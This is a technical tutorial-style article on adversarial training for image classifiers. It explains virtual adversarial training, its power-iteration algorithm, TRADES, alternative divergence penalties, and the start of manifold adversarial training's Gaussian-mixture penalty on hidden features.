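# Adversarial training that smooths hidden features as well as output labels, and its relation to virtual adversarial training

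## Background: hidden features, adversarial perturbations and smoothness

In a neural network that classifies images, the early layers turn an image into a vector of numbers, the hidden features, and the last layer turns that vector into a probability for each label. A small change to the image can move the hidden features without changing the predicted label. Most methods that train a network to resist small changes consider only the label probabilities, but some also penalise movement in the features.

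The central example is manifold adversarial training (MAT), from *Manifold Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2018). MAT adds a penalty on the features to an earlier method, virtual adversarial training (VAT), which penalises change in the label probabilities alone (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, 2017). Zhang and colleagues add this penalty because the features hold much more information about an image than a short list of label probabilities does. That is surely true, but it is less obvious whether a penalty on the features therefore achieves anything that a penalty on the labels does not.

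### A classifier as features plus a softmax layer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. The input x is the list of pixel values. One of these networks passes x through two hidden layers of 100 units each, then through an output layer with one unit per digit. It misclassified 1.64% of the test digits.

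The 100 numbers in the second hidden layer are the latent representation of the image, z = h(x), where h stands for all the layers up to that point. The output layer forms one weighted sum of these features for each digit, and a function called the softmax turns the ten sums into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top z+b_j)}$$

Here $w_k$ holds the weights for digit k and $b_k$ is a constant. If the sum for "4" exceeds the sum for "9" by 3 and the other eight sums are far lower, the network gives "4" a probability of about 0.95 and "9" about 0.05. The ten probabilities form the output distribution p(y|x), and the predicted label is the digit with the highest probability.

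Altering an image can change the label, the output distribution or the latent representation. The label retains the least detail about the image, and the latent representation the most. For example, the probability of "4" can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label. The 100 features can also change with little effect on the probabilities, because the probabilities depend on only ten weighted sums of those features.

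The individual entries of z need not mean anything on their own. Szegedy and colleagues collected the test images that most strongly activated one unit, and those that scored highest along a random direction in the feature space. Judging by eye, they found that the images in one group resembled one another about as much as those in the other. They inferred that the space as a whole carries the meaning. Methods in this field likewise mostly treat z as a point and measure how far it moves.

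In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing an image can move a model's hidden features without changing its answer, using models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They shifted, rotated or rescaled each image, or printed text such as a wrong answer on it, and compared the hidden vector just before the answer with the vector for the clean image. For a two-billion-parameter model, shifting the image changed 6.2% of answers, and the mean cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.995 (1 means the same direction). Printed text changed 19.2% of answers, with a mean similarity of 0.918.

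These averages include images whose answer changed, so they do not isolate the drift in images whose answer held. But if the 19.2% of images whose answer changed under printed text had accounted for all of the movement, their mean similarity would have been about 0.57, far below any average that Wani and colleagues report. Some of the drift therefore very likely came from images whose answer held. Most of the edits were ordinary and visible, not perturbations optimised to do damage.

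Researchers can measure changes in hidden features and output labels separately when the hidden features are named. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) does this for concept bottleneck models, in which a hidden layer predicts human-readable concepts and the label depends only on those concepts. It measures the rate at which concepts flip under a perturbation and the rate at which labels flip.

### Adversarial perturbations

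An adversarial perturbation is a small vector r added to an input to make a network err. Szegedy and colleagues found the first ones by optimisation. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the shortest r that made the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They found such a perturbation for every image they tried in every network they studied.

The perturbations were much smaller than the random noise that the same kind of network tolerates, so their direction matters far more than their size. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers from near-perfect to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable to a person, still left 51% of them correctly classified.

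Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a weighted sum $w^\top x$ is taken over n pixels, and each pixel can change by at most ε. Adding r = ε sign(w) to the pixels makes every change increase the sum, for a total increase of εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 and m = 0.1, the sum grows by 19.6, though no pixel changes by more than a quarter of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen inside them.

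This growth takes place in the hidden layers before it reaches the labels. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it layer by layer. If layer k can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $C_k$, the layers together can stretch it by at most the product of these factors. For AlexNet, an image network of the time, their bounds for the seven layers up to the last hidden one range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 198,000. A small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples, but, as they point out, a bound this large proves nothing by itself, because real perturbations may grow far less than it allows.

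*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives more direct evidence that successful attacks move the hidden features. It compares the hidden representations of adversarial images with those of real photographs. Many of the adversarial images were far from real images of their original class, and the great majority were closer to real images of the attacker's target class. So when the label changes, the features have usually moved too. Cases where the features move but the label stays the same remain an open question.

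### Adversarial training with labels

The obvious remedy is to train on the damaging inputs. Szegedy and colleagues did this on a small scale, but their search for r was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, later gave it, adversarial training solves

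$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, ε for the largest length allowed for r, and ℓ for the training loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label y. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbed input. Training alternates between the two, because each update of the weights changes which perturbation is worst.

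An exact solution of the inner problem is out of reach for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss by its linear approximation around x:

$$\ell(\theta,x+r,y)\approx \ell(\theta,x,y)+g^\top r,\qquad g=\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x,y)$$

The gradient g gives how fast the loss rises with each pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes it. We then choose the perturbation r that maximizes $g^\top r$ within a size limit. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the solution is r = ε sign(g), the "fast gradient sign method". If the Euclidean length of r may not exceed ε, the solution is r = ε g/‖g‖₂, a step of length ε in the direction of the gradient.

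In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, this single step, with ε = 0.25, made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on an equal mix of the clean loss and the perturbed loss reduced the error on perturbed digits to 17.9%. It also reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained this way with a different stopping rule averaged 0.782% over five runs.

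The gain on clean digits was only about ten to sixteen images in a test set of 10,000. This is weak evidence, but it suggested that resisting perturbations and classifying new images well could go together. Random noise was no substitute for adversarial perturbations in training, since networks trained with random pixel changes of up to the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits, depending on the type of noise.

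The 17.9% figure needs caution because Goodfellow and colleagues measured it with the same one-step attack they had trained against. Mądry and colleagues instead used an attack that takes many small gradient steps, returning to the allowed region after each one, and they reached similar loss values from widely scattered starting points. Networks they trained against this attack kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

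One-step training can also work. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started the single step from a random point near x and reached 45% on CIFAR-10 in six minutes of training. They also identified a failure they call "catastrophic overfitting", which they suspect had spoiled earlier attempts. Models trained with a quick approximation to the inner maximisation therefore need to be tested against a stronger attack.

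All of this requires the true label y, because the loss ℓ, whose gradient gives the perturbation, measures how far the network's prediction is from y. Miyato and colleagues removed the need for a label by measuring how far the prediction at x + r is from the network's own prediction at x, which requires a distance between distributions.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual choice. For two distributions p and q over the same labels,

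$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. For continuous quantities, such as feature vectors, the sum becomes an integral over densities.

Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for an image and (0.6, 0.4) for the perturbed image. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.365-0.139=0.226$$

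Both distributions favour the same class, so counting changed labels would not detect the loss of confidence that the divergence measures. Reversing the order gives KL(q‖p) of about 0.311. The divergence is asymmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, and a method has to specify which distribution goes first. VAT and MAT both put the clean input's distribution first.

The ordinary training loss is a special case of the KL divergence. If p puts all its weight on the true label y, only the term for y remains and KL(p‖q) = −log q(y). Adversarial training with labels therefore penalises divergence from the true label, while VAT penalises divergence from the network's current prediction.

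### Smoothness and unlabelled data

Penalising such a divergence encourages the network to be smooth, meaning that it gives nearby inputs nearly the same output distribution. This relies on the smoothness assumption, which Mey and Loog (2019), in *Improvability through Semi-Supervised Learning*, state roughly as the claim that two inputs close together probably share an output. For images, the assumption is hard to dispute at very small distances, since an invisible change does not turn a 4 into a 9. Szegedy and colleagues found that trained networks still violate it.

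Enforcing smoothness can help on new images because training data fix the network's behaviour at only finitely many points, and a flexible network can do almost anything in between. Miyato and colleagues treat a smoothness penalty as a prior belief that rules out many of these behaviours, on the grounds that most natural systems respond smoothly to their inputs.

Smoothing more likely helps with new images indirectly. A network that has to be nearly constant around every data point must change its label elsewhere, most naturally in the empty space between groups of similar images. The direct explanation, that a new image falls inside the smoothed region around a training image, probably accounts for little, because two people's handwritten 4s differ by far more than any imperceptible r.

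In semi-supervised learning, the network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, which are usually much cheaper to collect. A penalty that compares the output distributions at x and x + r does not use the label y, so it applies to every image, labelled or not. The network learns the classes from the labelled images, while the unlabelled ones show where the data are dense and the output should therefore stay constant.

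Miyato and colleagues illustrate the process with points in a plane and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the penalty was large along the border where the labels changed. According to *Virtual Adversarial Training*, the pressure to be smooth there let nearby labelled points dominate the prediction, until each cluster tended towards a single label.

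This relies on points in the same cluster sharing a class, as well as on smoothness at tiny distances. Mey and Loog describe this cluster assumption as one way of defining "close", and van Engelen and Hoos (2020), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning*, also treat the field's basic assumptions as closely connected. The assumption is strong, and Mey and Loog note that learning can be exponentially fast where it holds. Where two classes overlap, the same penalty spreads wrong labels as easily as correct ones.

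### Notation

The label penalty L is the KL divergence between the output distributions at the clean and the perturbed input:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big)$$

The latent penalty M is the corresponding quantity for the hidden features. A KL divergence compares distributions, whereas z is a single vector, so M first needs a rule that assigns a distribution $P_z$ to each z. MAT derives its rule from a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities with one for each class. Then

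$$M=\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{h(x)}\,\|\,P_{h(x+r)}\big)$$

MAT penalises both quantities, while VAT penalises only L. The notation here differs from the MAT paper's, which uses ε for the perturbation itself rather than the limit on its length.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| x | input | x |
| r | perturbation added to the input | ε |
| ε | largest length allowed for r | σ |
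| z = h(x) | latent representation, usually the last hidden layer | f(x, θ) |
| L | label penalty | $L_{KL}$ |
| M | latent penalty | $M_{KL}$ |

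## Smoothing the output distribution: virtual adversarial training and its relatives

VAT keeps the min–max form of adversarial training, but its inner search maximises the change from the network's own prediction p(y|x). Miyato and colleagues call this prediction a "virtual" label, because it stands in for the true distribution of labels for x, which nobody knows. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the r that moves the prediction furthest from it:

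$$r^*=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big)$$

Training then minimises the ordinary loss on the $N_l$ labelled images plus α times the average of L over all N images, labelled or not:

$$-\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}L(x,r^*)$$

Miyato and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that p(y|x) should be close to the true distribution when there are many labelled examples. This argument is weakest when labels are few, which is when VAT is most useful. But the virtual label does not have to be correct, because L measures only change in the prediction. L is 0 in a neighbourhood where a network gives the same wrong prediction throughout, and it is also 0 for a network that gives every image the same distribution.

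Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. They called the quantity it controls "local distributional smoothness" and defined it as −L at the worst perturbation, so a high value meant a smooth network. The 2017 paper kept the name but dropped the minus sign, so a high value there means a rough network.

The 2015 paper also tracked L during training on small synthetic problems. L started close to zero because an untrained network gives nearly uniform probabilities around every input. As the network fitted the labels, L rose more slowly with VAT than without it, where the rise was quick. Both networks ended with no training errors, but the one trained with VAT made far fewer errors on new points.

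### Why the gradient at the clean input gives no direction

The fast gradient method steps along the gradient of the loss at x. This fails for L because its gradient is zero at r = 0. The two distributions are identical there, so L is zero, the minimum of a KL divergence, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. Ordinary adversarial training avoids the problem because its loss compares the prediction with the true label, and that loss usually has a nonzero gradient at x.

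With no first-order term, the leading term in the expansion of L is quadratic:

$$L(r)\approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H r$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to r, taken at r = 0. For an image with n pixel values it has n rows and n columns. Among all r of length at most ε, the one that maximises $r^\top H r$ is εu, where u is the unit eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$. In other words, u is the direction that H stretches most, and $\lambda_1$ is the factor by which it stretches it. Substituting εu into the expansion gives

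$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(r)\approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$$

For example, suppose a two-class network is a single weighted sum passed through the logistic function, so that p = p(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀx)). Then H = p(1−p)wwᵀ. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is p(1−p)‖w‖², its top eigenvector points along w, and the penalty is about ½ε²p(1−p)‖w‖², as Miyato and colleagues derived in 2015.

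The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. VAT therefore penalises a steep slope mostly at inputs near the decision boundary. Training can reduce the penalty by making the slope gentler or by moving the boundary to where there are few inputs. Unlabelled images help through the second option. Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖w‖² by the same amount wherever the data lie.

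Weight decay also depends on how the network is parameterized. For example, if the weighted sum uses the cube of each weight, weight decay becomes a different penalty, but L stays the same because it depends only on the output distribution.

For a deep network with a softmax output, the same calculation gives

$$H=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J$$

where p is now the vector of label probabilities and J holds the derivatives of the label sums with respect to the pixels. With ten labels, the middle matrix has rank at most nine. So of the 784 independent directions in which an MNIST image can move, at most nine affect L to second order.

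### Power iteration

Computing the eigenvectors of H directly takes on the order of n³ operations. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is roughly 30 billion operations per image at every update. VAT uses power iteration instead. It starts from a random unit vector d and repeats

$$d\leftarrow \frac{Hd}{\|Hd\|_2}$$

Each multiplication by H scales the component of d along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component along u outgrows the rest unless d starts exactly perpendicular to u.

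Forming H would itself be expensive, but the method needs only the product Hd. The gradient of L is zero at r = 0 and changes at the rate Hd as r moves along d. A finite difference therefore gives the product from a single gradient:

$$Hd\approx\frac{\nabla_r L\big|_{r=\xi d}-\nabla_r L\big|_{r=0}}{\xi}=\frac{\nabla_r L\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

Here ξ is tiny, $10^{-6}$ in all the 2017 experiments. Rescaling the vector to unit length removes the division by ξ. So the procedure amounts to moving a very short distance from x in a random direction, to a point where L is no longer flat, and taking the gradient there.

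One multiplication by H can bring $d^\top Hd$ close to its maximum. Suppose H has two non-zero eigenvalues, 10 and 1, and d starts with equal components along the two eigenvectors. After one multiplication the components are in the ratio 10 to 1, and the new direction reaches about 99% of the maximum. The first multiplication also removes every part of d that lies outside the span of the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, of which there are at most nine.

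### The algorithm and its cost

With a single power iteration, one training update runs as follows:

1. Compute p(y|x) for each image in the batch with the current weights, and treat it as a constant.
2. Draw a random vector for each image and rescale it to a unit vector d.
3. Compute the prediction at x + ξd and its KL divergence from p(y|x), then backpropagate to the input to get the gradient g.
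4. Set r = εg/‖g‖₂. For more power iterations, replace d by g/‖g‖₂ and repeat step 3 before setting r.
5. Compute L at x + r, treating r as a constant, and backpropagate to the weights.
6. Add α times this gradient to the gradient of the labelled loss, and update the weights.

The algorithm box in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor ε in step 4, though its equations include it.

An update with K power iterations takes K + 2 backward passes: one for the labelled loss, K for the search and one for the penalty. When K = 1, this is three passes, compared with one for ordinary training. Miyato and colleagues therefore estimate that training with the penalty takes at most three times as much computation as training without it.

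Step 5 treats r as fixed, although r depends on the weights. If r were the exact maximiser, this would not change the gradient, because a small allowed shift in r at a maximum does not change L to first order. After one power iteration r is only approximate, so the omission does change the gradient. The 2015 paper reports that the missing term, when included, was so volatile that the penalty stopped working as a regulariser. Leaving it out gave smoother networks and lower test error.

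Treating p(y|x) as a constant in step 1 improved the results again. Each update then changes only the perturbed prediction, pulling it towards the clean one. This may not be the best choice for every network. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, applied the same search to a network that scores real and generated images while an image generator trains, and got the best results by letting the updates change both outputs.

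Using more than one power iteration did not improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four, differences well within the variation between runs. The penalty rose sharply between zero iterations and one, then levelled off. Miyato and colleagues infer that $\lambda_1$ was much larger than the second eigenvalue in their experiments, but add that this is not guaranteed for other data or networks.

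### Radius against penalty weight

For small ε, the penalty contributes about ½αε² times the average of $\lambda_1$ over the images to the objective. Only the product αε² matters, so doubling the radius ε has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty weight α, and it is enough to tune one of them. Miyato and colleagues fixed α = 1 throughout and tuned ε, which makes VAT fairly easy to use compared with methods that also train a generative model of the images.

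### Random perturbation training

If step 3 is skipped and r is simply a random vector of length ε, the result is random perturbation training, which Miyato and colleagues use as a control. A random direction has no preference for any eigenvector, so the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 r^\top Hr\big]=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\sum_i\lambda_i$$

VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue, while random perturbation training penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the number of pixels. In 784 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so most of its length goes into changes that have little effect on the network's output. If one eigenvalue dominates, the random vector has to be 28 times as long (the square root of 784) to produce the same average penalty. The 2015 MNIST experiments partly compensated for this by searching radii of 5 to 15 for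 random perturbations and 1 to 3 for VAT.

On MNIST with all 60,000 labels, networks with four hidden layers gave these test errors:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No added penalty | 1.11% |
| Random perturbation training | 0.84% |
| Adversarial training, limit on each pixel | 0.79% |
| Adversarial training, limit on Euclidean length | 0.71% |
| VAT | 0.64% |

Random smoothing achieves more than half of VAT's improvement over the baseline. VAT still classifies 20 more of the 10,000 test images correctly, a gap several times the variation between runs. Its lead over adversarial training with true labels is much less certain. That lead is only seven images, and the standard deviations are 0.05 points for VAT and 0.03 for adversarial training with the Euclidean limit. It is therefore safer to conclude that the virtual label does about as well as the real one here than to claim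 it does better.

The 2015 paper also compared the methods on two synthetic problems, one with two interlocking crescents and the other with two circles. Each had 16 training points along the curves, which lay in a plane that was linearly embedded in 100 dimensions. Random perturbation training produced a sensible boundary for the crescents but not for the circles. Only VAT and adversarial training with true labels produced sensible boundaries for both. Weight decay and random perturbations could also make L small, but they did so by flattening the network everywhere, which reduced accuracy.

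Miyato and colleagues conclude that the worst direction works better than a random one because the maximum in VAT's objective directs the smoothing to where the network is most sensitive. Noise could also explain part of the difference, since random perturbations give a different gradient at each update. To test this on MNIST, they averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at every update, which brought the noise early in training down to VAT's level. Random perturbation training still did worse, even after tuning.

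That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that one eigenvalue dominates. If $\lambda_1$ is much larger than the others, the sum of the eigenvalues is close to $\lambda_1$, and the two penalties differ by little more than a constant factor, which tuning can absorb. So either several eigenvalues matter, or the difference arises where the quadratic approximation fails. The second seems more likely given the radii that worked best.

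### When the best radius is not small

The derivation above assumes a small ε. Miyato and colleagues found that a person could hardly tell the perturbed images their trained networks generated at small radii from the originals. But on CIFAR-10, the radius with the best validation performance produced images "on the verge of total corruption". Performance fell at larger radii, which they attribute to smoothing the output over images that no longer look natural.

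At such a radius, the formula ½ε²λ₁ is no longer reliable, and neither is the trade-off between α and ε², so both α and ε may need tuning. Power iteration may also miss the worst direction, because it finds the direction in which L curves most at x, and a long step may increase L more in a different direction.

The quadratic form also takes the same value at r and −r, so which one VAT uses depends on power iteration's random starting vector. This makes no difference for a tiny step, but it matters for a long one. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a perturbation shifts the weighted sum by 3, the quadratic approximation gives L ≈ 0.41 in either direction. The true value is 0.77 if the shift is towards the boundary and 0.20 if it is away from it. So at large radii, perhaps half of VAT's perturbations are much weaker than the word "adversarial"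 suggests.

The method is still valid because step 5 computes the actual KL divergence at x + r, not the quadratic approximation. VAT therefore penalises a real change in the prediction, though r may not point in the direction that changes the prediction most.

The argument for smoothness also weakens, because it is unclear what a network should predict for a nearly destroyed image. At its best radius, VAT seems to work more like strong data augmentation than like protection against imperceptible attacks. Its robustness to strong attacks has to be tested separately.

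A network trained at a fixed radius can learn to resist perturbations of about that size but not smaller ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting after one-step adversarial training with true labels. One network trained at a radius of 8/255 kept high accuracy against one-step perturbations of size 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. VAT also evaluates L at a single length, so it could in principle have the same problem. Terjék draws the length at random at each update, which should help.

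### TRADES

TRADES applies nearly the same penalty to the problem of resisting attacks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MAT, proposed it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p(y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big)\Big]$$

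The first term uses the true label to make the network accurate on clean images. The second makes its prediction stable without using the true label. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training combines the two aims by comparing the prediction on the perturbed image with the true label. Separating them lets the user choose, through a weight β, how much clean accuracy to give up for stability.

Formally, this is VAT's objective with a label for every image. The main difference is the inner search. VAT estimates a direction from the curvature at x and takes one step of length ε. TRADES runs a multi-step search on the KL divergence, like that of Mądry and colleagues, so it responds to the shape of L throughout the region and not only at the centre. Like VAT, it has to start slightly away from x because the gradient at x is zero. With ten steps, a TRADES update takes about twelve backward passes,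 compared with three for VAT.

TRADES and VAT also limit r differently. TRADES usually limits the change in each pixel, commonly to 8/255, whereas VAT limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Researchers tune TRADES for accuracy under attack, so they take the radius from the attack that the network has to withstand. They tune VAT for accuracy on new clean images, so they can use a radius that badly distorts the images, as long as the validation error falls.

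In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained TRADES and standard multi-step adversarial training three times each. The table gives the mean accuracies for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Dataset | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
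|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 46.75% | 16.60% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, TRADES gains 0.9 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but loses more than 3 points of clean accuracy. On the two datasets with more classes, it is slightly less robust. Wang and colleagues used a larger network and found TRADES more robust under AutoAttack by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100, and equally robust on Tiny ImageNet. A KL penalty between outputs is therefore competitive with training on the true label at x + r, but not clearly better.

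### Other ways to measure the change in the output

VAT and TRADES both use the KL divergence with the clean prediction first. Other options are to reverse the order, add the two orders together or use another divergence, but most of these choices hardly matter at small radii. For a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.89, 0.11), the KL divergence is 0.000525 with the clean prediction first and 0.000540 with it second. For the larger change in the earlier example, to (0.6, 0.4), the values were 0.226 and 0.311.

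Both orders of the KL divergence have the same Hessian H at r = 0. Their sum, the symmetric KL divergence, has the Hessian 2H. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, has the Hessian H/4. At small radii, swapping one of these divergences for another is therefore the same as changing the penalty weight. When the prediction changes a lot, the KL divergence can grow without limit, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, which limits the influence of the few images whose predictions change most.

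Squared error between the logits (the label scores before the softmax) counts a change of 1 in a logit equally whether the network is undecided or nearly certain. The KL divergence, by contrast, gives little weight to changes that barely affect the probabilities.

In *RegMix*, Liu and Ojha (2025) compared a symmetric KL penalty with squared error. Their baseline was a fast adversarial training method that penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs at two perturbed versions of an image, one from the start of the attack and one from its end. They replaced the squared distance with a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both orders, with weights of 50 and 20 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy went from 49.51% to 49.73%, and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 81.43%.

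A gain of 0.22 points is about as large as the standard deviation between runs that Wang and colleagues measured for similar networks, so it may well be due to chance. In Liu and Ojha's results for a larger network attacked at twice the radius, the squared-error method did better than theirs, with 34.81% against 33.70%, although they state that their method also does better under stronger attacks. Adding a further KL term that pulls the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, as in TRADES, raised the ResNet-18 figure to 49.86% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.08%.

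*D2R* (2025) provides better evidence that KL and squared error can complement each other. Liu, Liang and colleagues train two networks together, a small guide trained on clean images and a larger target trained on perturbed ones. Their loss includes both the squared error and the KL divergence between the guide's clean output and the target's perturbed output. Raising the weight of the KL term from 0 to 30 increased the target's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.80% to 53.87%, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.35% to 85.87%. The robust gain is probably real, but it is small compared with the loss of clean accuracy. TRADES users face a similar tradeoff when they raise β.

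Liu and colleagues also include a term that they call symmetric KL, but it is really the absolute difference between the two orders:

$$\big|\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\,\big|$$

The difference between the two orders of KL divergence is an odd quantity to minimise, because it can be zero even when the distributions disagree strongly. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.9), both orders give 1.76. Raising the weight of this term from 1 to 20 changed AutoAttack accuracy from 53.87% to 54.04%, which is too little to show that the term has any effect.

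KL and squared error are also more closely related than they look. Liu and Ojha cite *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), in which Cui, Tian and colleagues show that the KL loss splits into a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy. The gradients show where the two parts come from. Let p be the clean prediction, with label sums $a_i$, and q the perturbed prediction, with label sums $b_i$. Then

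$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial b_i}=q_i-p_i$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial a_i}=p_i\sum_j p_j\big[(a_i-b_i)-(a_j-b_j)\big]$$

The gradient through the perturbed output is the same as that of an ordinary cross-entropy loss with $p$ as the target. The gradient through the clean output is the same as that of a squared error between the clean and perturbed differences in logits, with each pair of labels weighted by $p_ip_j$.

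VAT treats the clean prediction as a constant, so it uses only the cross-entropy part. Adding a squared error, or letting gradients flow through both outputs, restores something like the part that VAT discards. This may explain some of the benefit of combined losses, though the experiments in *D2R* change too many other things to confirm it.

### Label smoothing is something else

The phrase "smoothing the labels" is easily confused with label smoothing, a common training technique that has little to do with VAT. Label smoothing changes the target in the ordinary loss so that every label gets a little probability, instead of 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. With ten labels and a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true label and 0.01 for each of the others.

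The technique needs a true label for every image, uses no perturbation and never compares the predictions for two inputs. It makes the probabilities less extreme at each training image, whereas VAT makes them change less from one input to the next, whatever their values. A network can match softened targets at every training image and still change its prediction abruptly a short distance away. A network that is 99.9% confident throughout a neighbourhood can have an L of almost zero.

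VAT and label smoothing can even have opposite effects on the network's confidence. For semi-supervised learning, Miyato and colleagues often add a term to VAT that minimises the entropy of the predictions, which makes the network more confident on every image. Label smoothing would make it less confident on labelled images. They report that the entropy term especially helps image classification with few labels.

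## Measuring change in hidden features with a KL divergence

The latent penalty M needs a rule that turns the feature vector z into a distribution $P_z$. The rule has to spread probability beyond the single point z, because otherwise the divergence between two different feature vectors would be infinite, however close they are. Some networks avoid this problem by outputting a distribution over features for each input. MAT uses a Gaussian mixture that it fits to the features during training.

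### One Gaussian per class

Zhang and colleagues assume that the features of each class form one bell-shaped cloud. For class j, the density of the cloud at z is

$$\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}|\Sigma_j|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(z-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma_j^{-1}(z-\mu_j)\Big)$$

Here D is the number of features and $\mu_j$ is the centre of the cloud. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ records how widely each feature varies within the class and which features vary together. With C classes, which MAT assumes to be equally common, the mixture is

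$$u(z)=\frac1C\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

(The MAT paper writes M for the number of classes, but here M is the latent penalty.)

MAT does not learn the means and covariances by gradient descent. After each update of the network's weights, it groups the labelled images in the batch by class and moves the stored values slightly towards those of the batch:

$$\mu_j\leftarrow\gamma\,\mu_j+(1-\gamma)\,\frac1{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}z_i,\qquad \Sigma_j\leftarrow\gamma'\,\Sigma_j+(1-\gamma')\,\frac1{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}z_iz_i^\top$$

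where $N_j$ is the number of images of class j in the batch, and γ and γ′ are constants between 0 and 1. A single batch would give very noisy estimates, since 32 labelled images from ten classes include only about three of each. The averages also have to follow the features as the weights change. Unlabelled images play no part in this step.

The later formulas use the inverse of each $\Sigma_j$. Zhang and colleagues compute it directly when there are few features. When there are many, they suggest keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, which ignores how the features vary together.

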